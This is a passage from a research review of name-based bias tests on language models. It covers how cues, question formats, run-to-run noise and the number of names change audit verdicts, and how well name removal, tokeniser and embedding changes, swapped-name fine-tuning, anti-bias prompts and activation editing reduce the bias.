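A name also has less room to influence the answer in a pain case than in an offer for an unspecified bicycle. In a pilot, the prompt included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated it every time. Young and Matthews removed the rating, but the clinical details still determined most of each score. In the first study, one small Llama model gave each case a fixed rating whoever the patient was, so its lack of bias in pain ratings shows little about how it treats names. Responses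 varied much more between models than between patients. For White men whose race the prompt stated, Gemma 3 recommended the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of responses and the small Llama model in 93 percent.

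## Why name-based tests reach different verdicts

Studies of hiring, advice and medical care have found some models that favour White names, some that favour Black names and some that treat the two alike. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared eight earlier tests. Two found that models favoured women and minority groups, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Models differ, but researchers have also reached conflicting conclusions about a single model, GPT-3.5. Their tests differed in how they signalled race, what kind of answer they required, how they allowed for random variation and which names they used.

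### Names, dialect and stated identity

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues to the same identity lead to the same conclusion. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The name cue was a line before the question giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The explicit cue was a similar line stating the user's race or gender. For the third cue, they placed the question after a conversation between a chatbot and a Black or White person. For the fourth, they translated the question into African American Vernacular English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

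For each question, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the model's average answer from its answer without any cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | .99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets, same race | .92 |
| Names and explicit statements, same race | .84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same race | about .7 |
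| Dialect and other cues, same race | .49 |
| Black names and White names | .99 |
| Explicitly Black and explicitly White users | .89 |

The choice of name list hardly affected the average answers, even though the three lists had few names in common. Black and White names also moved the answers in almost the same way, so most of the shift came from adding a name at all, not from the race it suggested.

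A high correlation does not rule out a racial gap. If a model recommended $1,000 less to everyone with a Black name, the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly. The average answers are better evidence, and in the name tests they were usually close to equal for Black and White users. Each shift is also an average over many names, so the effects of individual names could have cancelled out.

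The gap may be small partly because the models seldom connected these names with race. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to classify the user in the same prompts as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue suggested a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Names from voter files | 11.2% | 0% | 35.6% |
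| Names from mortgage records | 4.7% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Names from Elder and Hayes's survey | 4.7% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |

The voter list did best, probably because it contains highly distinctive names such as Jadarius and Tkeyah, while the other two lists include less distinctive ones such as Percy and Wanda. Llama and OLMo classified nearly all users as White when given no cue. For these two models, comparing Black and White names mostly meant comparing two sets of users whom the model would have labelled White.

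When a model often fails to infer race from a name, a test measures a smaller average effect. Suppose that GPT-5.2 changed its salary advice by $1,000 whenever it inferred that the user was Black, and otherwise ignored the cue. At the rates in the table, the average change would be $993 with explicit statements, $356 with names from the voter files and $86 with names from the survey. A test using the survey names might find no effect, even though the model treats users differently once it has identified their race. Consistent with this, inferred race had a larger effect than the race signalled by the cue wherever inferred race was significant in Tonneau and colleagues' regressions.

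Recognition also depends on how the name appears. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models full names such as Jamal Washington with no other text, and the models identified the intended race every time. A first name in front of a medical question is a much weaker signal of race.

Dialect can also affect answers by changing the wording of the question itself. OLMo never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet it recommended salaries about 8 percent lower when the question was in dialect. It may have been responding to grammar and vocabulary alone. The comparison was with questions in standard English with no other cue, so it does not show how OLMo would treat a dialect associated with White speakers. Still, a model that gives Tyrone and Todd the same advice may give worse advice to someone who writes in dialect or states their race.

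Tonneau and colleagues examined how often the choice of cue would change a study's conclusion by comparing average answers for Black and White users in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two cues did not overlap. Each combination had up to eight cues, which form up to 28 pairs, so finding at least one conflict is less surprising than it may seem. The disagreement rate for single-cue studies is more informative, as a study using one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4 percent of the time. Names rarely disagreed with the majority. The gaps were modest, with the average answer for Black users between 8 percent below and 8 percent above that for White users.

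Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion from about 10.5 million responses by seven models. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a health question when the prompt contained no information about the user. When the user gave a name, it answered "yes" for a man's name and "no" for a woman's or unisex name. When users stated their gender instead, it answered "no" to all of them. Overall, explicit statements produced stronger bias than subtler cues.

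Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked five open models to write self-descriptions and social-media profiles as people from various groups. The results were less stereotyped when the prompt signalled the group with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", than when it named the group outright. The study examined how models portray people, which may differ from how models advise them.

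### Ratings, decisions and rankings

Lukk argues that much of the disagreement comes from the format of the question. In *FairFund-Bench*, 14 models considered requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and the applicants' names and circumstances varied. When the models rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black names .09 points more and Asian names .05 points more than White names. When they ranked several requests, they placed Asian names .067 positions lower than White names, and Black and White names did not clearly differ.

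The models also divided $10,000 among the applicants. When the requests were identical except for race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the requests also described different circumstances, the average gap between White and other names rose from $36 to $121. Lukk averaged the absolute sizes of the gaps, so chance gaps don't cancel out and the average is above zero even when names have no effect. Equal splits have no chance gaps, so some of the increase may be noise.

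Test format can't explain all the conflicting results. Gaebler and colleagues found that models favoured minority applicants, while Salinas and colleagues found mostly worse outcomes for Black names, even though both studies asked about one person at a time.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked profiles in sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests.

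The 36 planned comparisons covered three fields, three formats and four contrasts: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names were rated .047 points higher than White names (95 percent interval .002 to .092), about half the advantage that Lukk found. In the hiring rankings, the interval for Black names was −.15 to .20 positions, too wide to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian names.

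A study may also find no disparity because its method could not have detected one. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran the same analysis on the altered data.

| Planted disparity | Estimated disparity | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | .03 | −.12 to .17 |
| .10 | .08 | −.07 to .22 |
| .25 | .19 | .14 to .25 |
| .50 | .48 | .33 to .62 |

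The estimates rise with the planted disparities, and the method clearly detects the two larger ones, but it does not reliably detect disparities as small as those in dispute.

They therefore also used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual method is to calculate a 90 percent confidence interval and see whether all of it lies within the margin. They set the margin for rankings at Lukk's .067 positions and added 600 sets of profiles to the original 150 in hiring. With these added, the estimated difference between Black and White names was .008 positions, with a standard error of .027. The interval is .008 ± 1.645 × .027, or −.036 to .052. It lies entirely within the margin, so a gap of .067 positions is unlikely in either direction. They disclose that they decided to collect the additional data after seeing the first result.

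This bound applies only to Black and White names in hiring, although the .067 penalty used as the margin was for Asian names. The study could reliably detect ranking differences only if they were at least .132 positions in lending and .232 in triage, so it could not rule out a .067 penalty in either. The models could also give tied ranks, and a test that forbids ties might find a penalty. For hiring ratings, the data only narrowly exclude an advantage of .09 points and do not rule out a smaller one.

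The study also does not refute Lukk's findings about requests for aid. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original requests to their five models, the estimates were in the same directions as before, but both intervals included zero.

The candidate listed first gained .11 positions, or .094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was .049 standard deviations, but the data could not establish that list position had a larger effect. If a test lists White candidates first more often than others, an effect of order may look like an effect of race.

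When only the names differ, models usually recognise the test as one of fairness. In these transparent tests, they ranked all four candidates equally every time. They also did so when the four profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not specific to race. Because ties leave no difference in rank to measure, all the ranking results come from sets of differing profiles.

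### Random variation between runs

A model may score the same applicant differently when it receives the same request twice. A name effect must be distinguishable from this variation, which is called the noise floor. Morla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku changed its score in about two-thirds of repeated requests. Researchers often reduce the variation by setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. This does not always eliminate it. One model running on local hardware at temperature zero gave two different decisions in response to three identical requests.

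*AgentFairBench* measures how 48 invented profiles fare in hiring, lending and triage with names from six groups: White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is usually larger than the gap between two. The obvious analysis, which compares the gap across the six groups with the gap between two runs of the same prompt, therefore suggests bias even when names have no effect.

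Suppose a model gives an applicant either 70 or 80 points, with equal probability, whatever the name. Two runs differ by 10 points half the time, so the average difference is 5. With six names, the range is 10 points unless all six scores are the same, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. The average range is therefore 10 × 31/32, or about 9.7. A researcher who divides 9.7 by 5 would conclude that the spread between groups is nearly twice the noise, even though the names had no effect on the scores.

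If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average difference between two runs is 1.128σ and the average range of six is 2.534σ. The ratio is about 2.25. For yes-or-no decisions it depends on the probability p of a "yes":

ratio = [1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶] ÷ [2p(1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that six decisions are not all the same, and the denominator is the probability that two decisions differ. If 10 percent of the model's decisions are "yes", these probabilities are .469 and .18, and their ratio is 2.6.

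Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, treating a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. Comparing the range across six groups with the range across six runs of the same prompt corrects it. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt type, 32 were above the noise floor under the faulty method and 10 under the corrected one. In most of those 10, the model repeated its answers so exactly that the noise floor was close to zero, which makes the ratio unreliable.

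Small effects can be consistent without widening the range. A permutation test checked for such effects by shuffling the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled group averages differed as much as the real ones. Because the shuffling was within profiles, each profile was compared only with itself under other names. Four of 34 combinations remained significant after correction, all of them in hiring. Two were from Claude Sonnet, one from Claude Fable and one from Llama 3.1 8B.

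White men's names had the lowest average in all four significant results, between 1.44 and 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group. The differences between groups were only 0.16 to 0.31 times as large as the noise between runs. The direction is less certain than the existence of a difference, because the shuffling test does not establish which group is lowest. In one combination that narrowly missed significance, Claude Haiku gave Black men's names the lowest average, 4.54 points below the highest group. The four significant results are not independent, since every model saw the same 30 names.

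One possible explanation is ease of pronunciation. Ten volunteers rated how easy the names were to pronounce, and White men's names averaged 4.54 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the other names. Geoffrey Schroeder was the hardest, at 3.1. After Morla and colleagues removed both names with the surname Schroeder, White men's names remained lowest in three of the four combinations, and the gap grew in two. This is some evidence against the explanation, but there were too few names to rule it out. A language model does not pronounce names, but those that people find awkward may also be rare or unusually spelled.

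### How many names a test needs

With five names per group, *AgentFairBench* cannot separate the effect of a group from the effects of the particular names that represent it. The problem is worse with one or two names per group. If a test uses only Greg and Jamal, a difference in results could be due to race or to anything else that distinguishes the words "Greg" and "Jamal". Repeating the question measures the difference between the two names more precisely, but does not show whether other names would produce it.

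Suppose that each name has its own effect on a model's score, unrelated to race, and that these effects have a standard deviation of τ. A test uses J names per group and collects n answers for each name. If the answers for one name vary with a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the gap between two groups is

Var(gap) = 2 × [τ² ÷ J + σ² ÷ (J × n)]

Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. The table shows what remains if τ is 1 point, n is very large and race has no effect.

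| Names per group | Typical size of the gap (standard deviation) | Chance of a gap of at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 32% |
| 5 | .63 | 11% |
| 20 | .32 | 0.2% |

Ignoring this can make a chance gap look conclusive. Suppose σ is 5 points and a researcher collects 10,000 answers for each of two names. Treating all the answers as independent evidence about race gives a standard error of 5 × √(2 ÷ 10,000), or 0.07. A gap of 1.4 points, which is typical for two arbitrary names, would be 20 standard errors from zero.

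Treating names as random effects avoids this error. The statistical model gives each name its own adjustment, assumes the adjustments come from a common distribution, and estimates τ from how much names in the same group differ. The margin of error then depends on the number of names as well as the number of answers. τ cannot be estimated with one name per group, and the estimate is very rough with two. In Young and Matthews's pain study, for example, one of the two White men's names accounted for almost all of an apparent difference.

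Most studies draw conclusions about Black or White names in general, so the names they test are a sample. Ignoring variation among names would be reasonable only if a researcher cared about just those names. Gao and colleagues adjusted their margins of error because each job advertisement appeared in four pairs of profiles, but they did not adjust for names that appeared in many pairs. Their margins therefore describe how the results might vary with other advertisements, but not with other names. The study also tested all 14 models with names from the same lists, so agreement among the models could partly reflect those names.

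The equivalence result for hiring rankings has the same limitation. Vohra and Ravikiran first analysed the additional rankings with a model that included random effects for names. Its interval was five times as wide as the original sample's, despite four times as much data. They attribute this to the difficulty of separating names from race in the calculation, and they switched to a model without random effects for names. Their bound of .052 positions is therefore more secure for the ten Black and ten White names in the study than for such names in general. Individual names seemed to matter little in the study's other analyses, where leaving out any one name shifted the main estimates by no more than .02 standard deviations.

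Random effects cannot correct for a biased selection of names, such as a list of only the most distinctive ones. Comparing results across large lists from different sources can help reveal this bias. Tonneau and colleagues found similar average results with three lists, which suggests that those results do not depend on one choice of names.

### Checks for a sound test

Before running a name test, a researcher can ask the model which group it associates with each name, using the same kind of prompt as the test. If the model rarely recognises the group, a null result may mean only that the cue was too weak. Repeating the test with dialect and explicit statements of group membership would help, as long as the researcher reports the results for each cue separately, because an average could hide effects in opposite directions.

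Every name should appear equally often with every profile and in every list position, but this is easy to get wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested one rewording of their instructions, their schedule assigned Black names to weaker applications. With the original wording, these applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. The new wording therefore appeared to lower the ratings of Black names by .32 points, but the effect fell to −.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications.

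The number of profiles and repeated runs should depend on the smallest effect that would matter. Morla and colleagues calculate that a test with 24 profiles and two runs each would detect a group difference half as large as the noise between runs only 66 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for 36 profiles and three runs each. Researchers can plant disparities in the data to confirm that the whole procedure detects an effect of that size. Setting an equivalence margin before the data arrive prevents them from choosing one that suits the result.

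Results also need a date and an exact model version. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models acting as investors in September 2025, varying the names and universities of start-up founders. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth kept its identifier, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Under New York City's hiring law, a bias audit can remain valid for up to a year.

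None of these checks separates the effect of race from the effect of a name's rarity. Tonneau and colleagues, Vohra and Ravikiran, and Morla and colleagues did not match their names on frequency in training text or on token count. In *AgentFairBench*, volunteers rated the familiarity of Black names at 3.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 for White names, so the two sets of names probably differed in frequency too. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing Black and White names that occur about equally often in a public text collection and have the same number of tokens in the model under test.

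Matching names on frequency and token count removes many names typical of a group, so researchers should report the unmatched comparison as well. Suppose Black names score 2 points lower than White names across the full lists, but only half a point lower among the matched names. The 2-point gap is the better estimate of the disadvantage facing people with typical names. The drop to half a point suggests that frequency and token count account for much of that gap, unless the matched names also differ from the rest in another way, such as social class.

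## Ways to reduce name effects

The most direct way to prevent a name effect is to remove the name from the text the model receives. If two applications differ only in the name, removing it gives the model the same text twice, so any remaining difference in its output is random variation. This works whether the effect came from the name's rarity, its token count or the group it suggests. It also works with any model, because it doesn't require retraining the model or access to its internals.

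A system usually replaces names with placeholders so that the sentences still make sense. It should use the same placeholder for everyone, except that a text about two people needs two different ones. In An's dissertation, for example, X and Y replaced the names of the speakers in film dialogues. If the output is a letter or a summary, software can put the real names back.

Removing a name makes a model less accurate when the answer depends on the name. A model that reads "X" in place of each name can't give Adam Smith's birth date or use names to check whether two medical records belong to the same patient.

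Names must also be removed before any model reads them. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write résumés from 30 anonymous profiles supplied by a German job-matching company, pairing each profile with 40 German and Turkish names. They then deleted the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles, for instance changing *Beraterin* (female consultant) to *Berater*.

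A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still reliably distinguish résumés the models had written for women's names from those written for men's. It was much less successful at distinguishing German from Turkish names. The profiles contained no information about gender, so the names must have caused the differences in wording between the women's and men's résumés. Deleting names from résumés that applicants wrote with a chatbot may therefore not remove the names' influence, because it may already have affected the wording.

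### What other text in a résumé reveals

People also reveal their background in the rest of a résumé. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities and hobbies to 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, producing 4,000 variants for four ethnicities and two genders. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone and used hobbies and activities to infer gender. They favoured résumés containing details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

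Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Beyond the Name* that deleting the languages from résumés would not be enough. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. All versions listed English as the only language and differed only in an additional information section, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none. The hints were explicit, subtle or drawn from community involvement.

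Nine open models had to name the applicant's background or answer that they could not tell. Overall, they identified the intended group 75.7 percent of the time. They were always right when the hints were explicit, but with subtle hints the rate ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent across models.

This information barely affected the models' scores. Chen and Xiao estimate that any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. The yes-or-no decisions were less informative, because most models shortlisted everyone. All the résumés met every mandatory requirement and most of the desirable ones, so the test provides little evidence about borderline applicants, for whom a small bias matters most. Tan and colleagues found different outcomes, but their résumés also varied in the languages listed.

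Deleting the whole section would remove these hints, but the employer would need to delete it from every résumé. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between a résumé with a neutral additional section and the same résumé without it, the models chose the longer one 64.8 percent of the time. An applicant who lost the section while others kept it would be at a disadvantage unrelated to ethnicity.

### Changing the tokeniser or the embeddings

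When the name can't be removed, developers could try to improve how models handle rare and split words. Three methods from research on language modelling and translation might help, but no study appears to have tested them on first names.

BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues proposed for machine translation in 2020, randomly skips some byte-pair encoding merges during training, so the tokeniser splits the same word in different ways. In the earlier example, "Emily" becomes a single token after four merges. If the tokeniser skips the third, which joins "mi" and "ly", the model receives "E", "mi" and "ly". The model therefore learns to combine pieces even for common names, which might narrow the gap in how it handles single-token and split names. But the method doesn't add any sentences containing "Latisha", so it gives the model no more information about how people use that name.

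Gong and colleagues found that the embeddings of rare words cluster together, and proposed a way to reduce this. They train a second, small network to tell from a word's embedding whether the word is rare or common, and train the embeddings to make that network fail. This should stop rare names from clustering just because they are rare. But the method changes the embeddings of individual tokens, so it would have less effect on names that the tokeniser splits into common pieces.

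Syntactic smoothing changes what the model learns from each word. In ordinary training, the model predicts a token and the correct answer gets all the credit. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) gives part of the credit to other tokens with a similar grammatical role:

target for token i = 1 − α if i is the correct token, and α × s(i, j) ÷ Σₖ s(k, j) otherwise

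Here j is the correct token, α is the share given to other tokens, and s measures how similarly two tokens are distributed over 12 parts of speech. If α is .2, the correct token gets .8 and the remaining .2 is divided among the others, so rare tokens receive some training even when they don't occur.

The paper measures the result with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's frequency bias is its accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more common words, minus its accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the rarer ones. This bias was as large as 13.7 percentage points in standard models, and smoothing reduced it in a small model trained on about 10 million tokens.

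The measure of similarity is probably too crude for names. The 12 categories group names with all other nouns, so a rare name would borrow as much from "table" as from "Nancy" if both are nearly always nouns. That could help a model use the name grammatically, but the model would learn little about people from it.

Giving every name its own token would remove differences in token count, but it would require a much larger vocabulary. Covering Nayeem and Rafiei's list, for example, would more than triple the vocabulary of GPT-5's tokeniser. Most of the new embeddings would belong to names that hardly ever occur, so training would barely adjust them, and the model would lose whatever it had learned from the pieces those names are now split into.

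Giving a name its own token would also leave the name's associations in place, because the new token would appear in the same sentences as the old pieces. An and Rudinger found that BERT treated Black and White women's names differently even when both were single tokens, so equal token counts do not ensure equal treatment.

### Fine-tuning on swapped names

Counterfactual data augmentation tries to weaken a model's associations with names by adding copies of training examples with the names swapped. An and Rudinger applied it to Social IQa. They used software to find the names in each training question and replaced them with random names from the groups in their study. More than 99 percent of the questions contained one or two names. The enlarged training set was 16 times the original size, and each combination of race, gender and token count appeared in it equally often.

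They then fine-tuned BERT on the enlarged set and repeated their main experiment. The classifier could still tell most groups of names apart by the wrong answers that misled the model. They reason that balanced fine-tuning data should have removed most of the bias if it had come mostly from fine-tuning. They conclude that name biases arise mainly in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text.

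The result supports the weaker conclusion, also stated in the paper, that pre-training contributes to the bias. Balanced data may fail to correct a bias whatever its source. The model learned to choose the right answer for many names, but the test used millions of new wrong answers designed to mislead it. The training did not require the model to reject a given wrong answer equally often for Nichelle and Nancy.

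The classifier's accuracy also can't show whether augmentation made the differences smaller. In the earlier two-word example, a name was .14 from one group's centroid and .57 from the other's. If training shrank all the differences between names to a tenth of their size, those distances would become .014 and .057, but the name would still be nearer to the same centroid and the accuracy would be unchanged. Comparing the success rates before and after augmentation would show whether the differences shrank.

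Post-training also affects bias in current chatbots. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversed racial gap in newer models to it. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that post-training shifted models' hiring biases and made them more similar across models. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that, over the stages of post-training, models came to describe people as female too often compared with US figures. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 percent in the fine-tuning data, which is too little to explain the shift, according to the paper. Counting how often groups appear in the training data may therefore not show how fine-tuning will change a bias.

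An and Rudinger leave open whether augmentation would work better on the pre-training text. An's dissertation provides some discouraging evidence. Versions of BERT altered with earlier methods for reducing race or gender bias, including one based on swapped data, still treated names differently on the same kind of test.

### Training for consistent answers

An's dissertation also proposes consistency-guided fine-tuning, which adds a penalty when a model's prediction changes with the name. Suppose a model gives the correct occupation a probability of .9 when a biography is about Bonnie and .6 when it is about Hunter. Augmentation alone pushes each probability towards 1 separately. Consistency-guided fine-tuning also penalises the gap of .3 between them.

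The task was to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. One biography describes somebody who works in food service and specialises in intuitive eating and sports nutrition. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the correct occupation, "dietitian", when the name was Bonnie, Laquinta or Ivory, but predicted "personal trainer" when it was Duc, Hunter or Dakota. Across many biographies of dietitians, how feminine a name was had a correlation of .68 with how often the model got the occupation right. For pastors, the correlation was −.55. Without this bias, both correlations would be near zero.

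After consistency-guided fine-tuning, the gender measures were closer to zero than in the original models or after other debiasing methods. The fine-tuning also slightly improved accuracy on the occupation task, while the other methods reduced it, and generally preserved accuracy on question-answering tests. One or two passes through the training data were enough. The improvement was about the same for names the model had not seen in fine-tuning, so the model had not just memorised a list of names.

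Results on two general tests of stereotyping were mixed, and the method usually worked better for occupations included in the fine-tuning. Surprisingly, the model did well on dietitian even when An left that occupation out.

This is a better result than An and Rudinger's, but the two are hard to compare. The studies used different models and tasks, and the dissertation measured the size of a gender gap, while An and Rudinger tested whether a classifier could detect any difference. A measure based on how feminine names are would also miss an equal penalty on rare men's and rare women's names. The same training could include rare and split names, and checking whether results agree across names of different frequencies would then show whether the training helps with them.

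Such a test is useful only if the original model has a measurable bias, as a later experiment illustrates. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to make a model's answers more consistent. For eight of its questions about personal finance, the gap between scores for men and women was not statistically significant before or after training, so the lack of a significant gap afterwards is not evidence that the training removed one.

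### Instructions against bias

Users who cannot retrain a model can instead tell it to ignore race and gender. Earlier studies found that this worked well in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether it still worked when hiring prompts included more realistic details.

One study used 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. It tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair-hiring principles. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested.

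Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three to reason before deciding removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For that test, they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

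Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. All these prompts included an anti-bias instruction, which may have pushed the models too far in the other direction. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found a similar pattern when testing stereotypes about occupations. With anti-stereotyping text in every prompt, accuracy was 95 percent on items that went against a stereotype and 80 percent on items that fitted one.

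Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may increase bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two further anti-bias prompts for hiring, and neither consistently reduced the gender gap.

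### Editing activations

Karvonen and Marks's alternative, affine concept editing, changes the model's activations (the vectors it computes at each layer). They first found a direction that distinguishes the groups. For race, they ran the model on invented decision scenarios about Black and White people, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number in the result by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. They did the same for gender.

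They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction for race or gender, ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint. The sum covers both directions. Suppose that activations for White names average 3 along the race direction and those for Black names average 1, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 0.9 moves up by 1.1, so both end at 2. Their components at right angles to that direction stay the same. The edit applies to every token in every layer.

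In the four open models, this reduced the gaps in the realistic tests to less than 2.5 percentage points in all cases and less than 1 in most. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Percentage of correct answers | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 73.2 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| With the edit | 69.5 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
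| Points lost | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A simpler version of the edit, which sets the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Using the midpoint changed the share of candidates accepted in the simple tests by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the gaps did not close just because the models began accepting or rejecting everyone.

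A race direction may also capture name rarity, so the edit could work partly by reducing an effect of rarity. One experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on the résumés with membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured candidates from Howard or Morehouse, and the same edit mostly removed the gap. Editing a direction that captured only the rarity of first names should not have had this effect. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, however, that the colleges may differ in prestige.

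The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who uses GPT or Claude through a web service can't apply it. It also covers only two racial groups (Black and White) and two genders (male and female). A model that can no longer distinguish gender could do worse on questions where gender matters, such as a patient's risk of ovarian cancer, and an overall exam score might not show this.

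There appears to be no direct replication on models from 2026, and related experiments give mixed results. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan, who removed race information from two small models in 2025. This cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed similar directions in a recommendation test. In one setting, removing Mistral's gender direction lowered the rate of gender-related recommendations by .169 and changed the rate of race-related ones by only .004. In other settings, the edits had almost no effect.

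An edit can also change a model's output without removing the information behind it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared ways of shifting Llama 2 7B's activations from one gender to the other. A probe identified the original gender 78.1 percent of the time before any edit and 89 to 99 percent of the time after edits with three existing methods, probably because the shift left a recognisable trace. The paper's own method lowered the probe's accuracy to 63.3 percent, but accuracy in identifying a person's profession also fell, from 56.2 to 49.5 percent. These methods push activations towards the other gender. Karvonen and Marks instead move both groups to the same midpoint, which may leave less of a trace.

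*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) also recommends comparing the removal of a chosen direction with the removal of random ones, and checking how often the model still gives a definite answer. In its tests on a benchmark of stereotypes, the improvement was not unique to removing the targeted direction. Karvonen and Marks's main results include no comparison with random directions. Their acceptance rates stayed stable, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain their results, but a random edit of the same size would test this more directly.

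### Which method addresses which cause

The table matches each method to the three possible causes of a name effect. Where there are no tests on names, the entries are based on how the method works.

| Method | Rarity | Splitting into tokens | Group association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the name | Yes | Yes | Yes, but other text can reveal the group |
| BPE-dropout | Little | Possibly | No |
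| Frequency-agnostic embeddings | Possibly, for single tokens | Little | No |
| Syntactic smoothing | Possibly, for grammar | Little | No |
| One token for every name | No, and could make it worse | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on swapped names | Possibly, for the names included | Possibly | Groups still separable in BERT |
| Consistency-guided fine-tuning | Possibly, if it includes rare names | Possibly, if it includes split names | Yes, for gender and occupation |
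| Anti-bias instructions | No | No | Unreliable |
| Editing activations | Only if the direction also captures rarity | Only if the direction also captures splitting | Yes, in four open models |

For résumé screening, removing names is the obvious first step because developers can do it without knowing what causes the name effects. Where a model needs the name, consistency-guided fine-tuning is the most adaptable of these methods, since developers can choose which names it covers. A developer who suspects that splitting names into several tokens causes the effects could train two otherwise identical models, one with BPE-dropout, and compare them. If BPE-dropout narrowed the gap between whole and split names but left the gap between groups unchanged, the remaining difference would need a remedy aimed at what the model associates with names.
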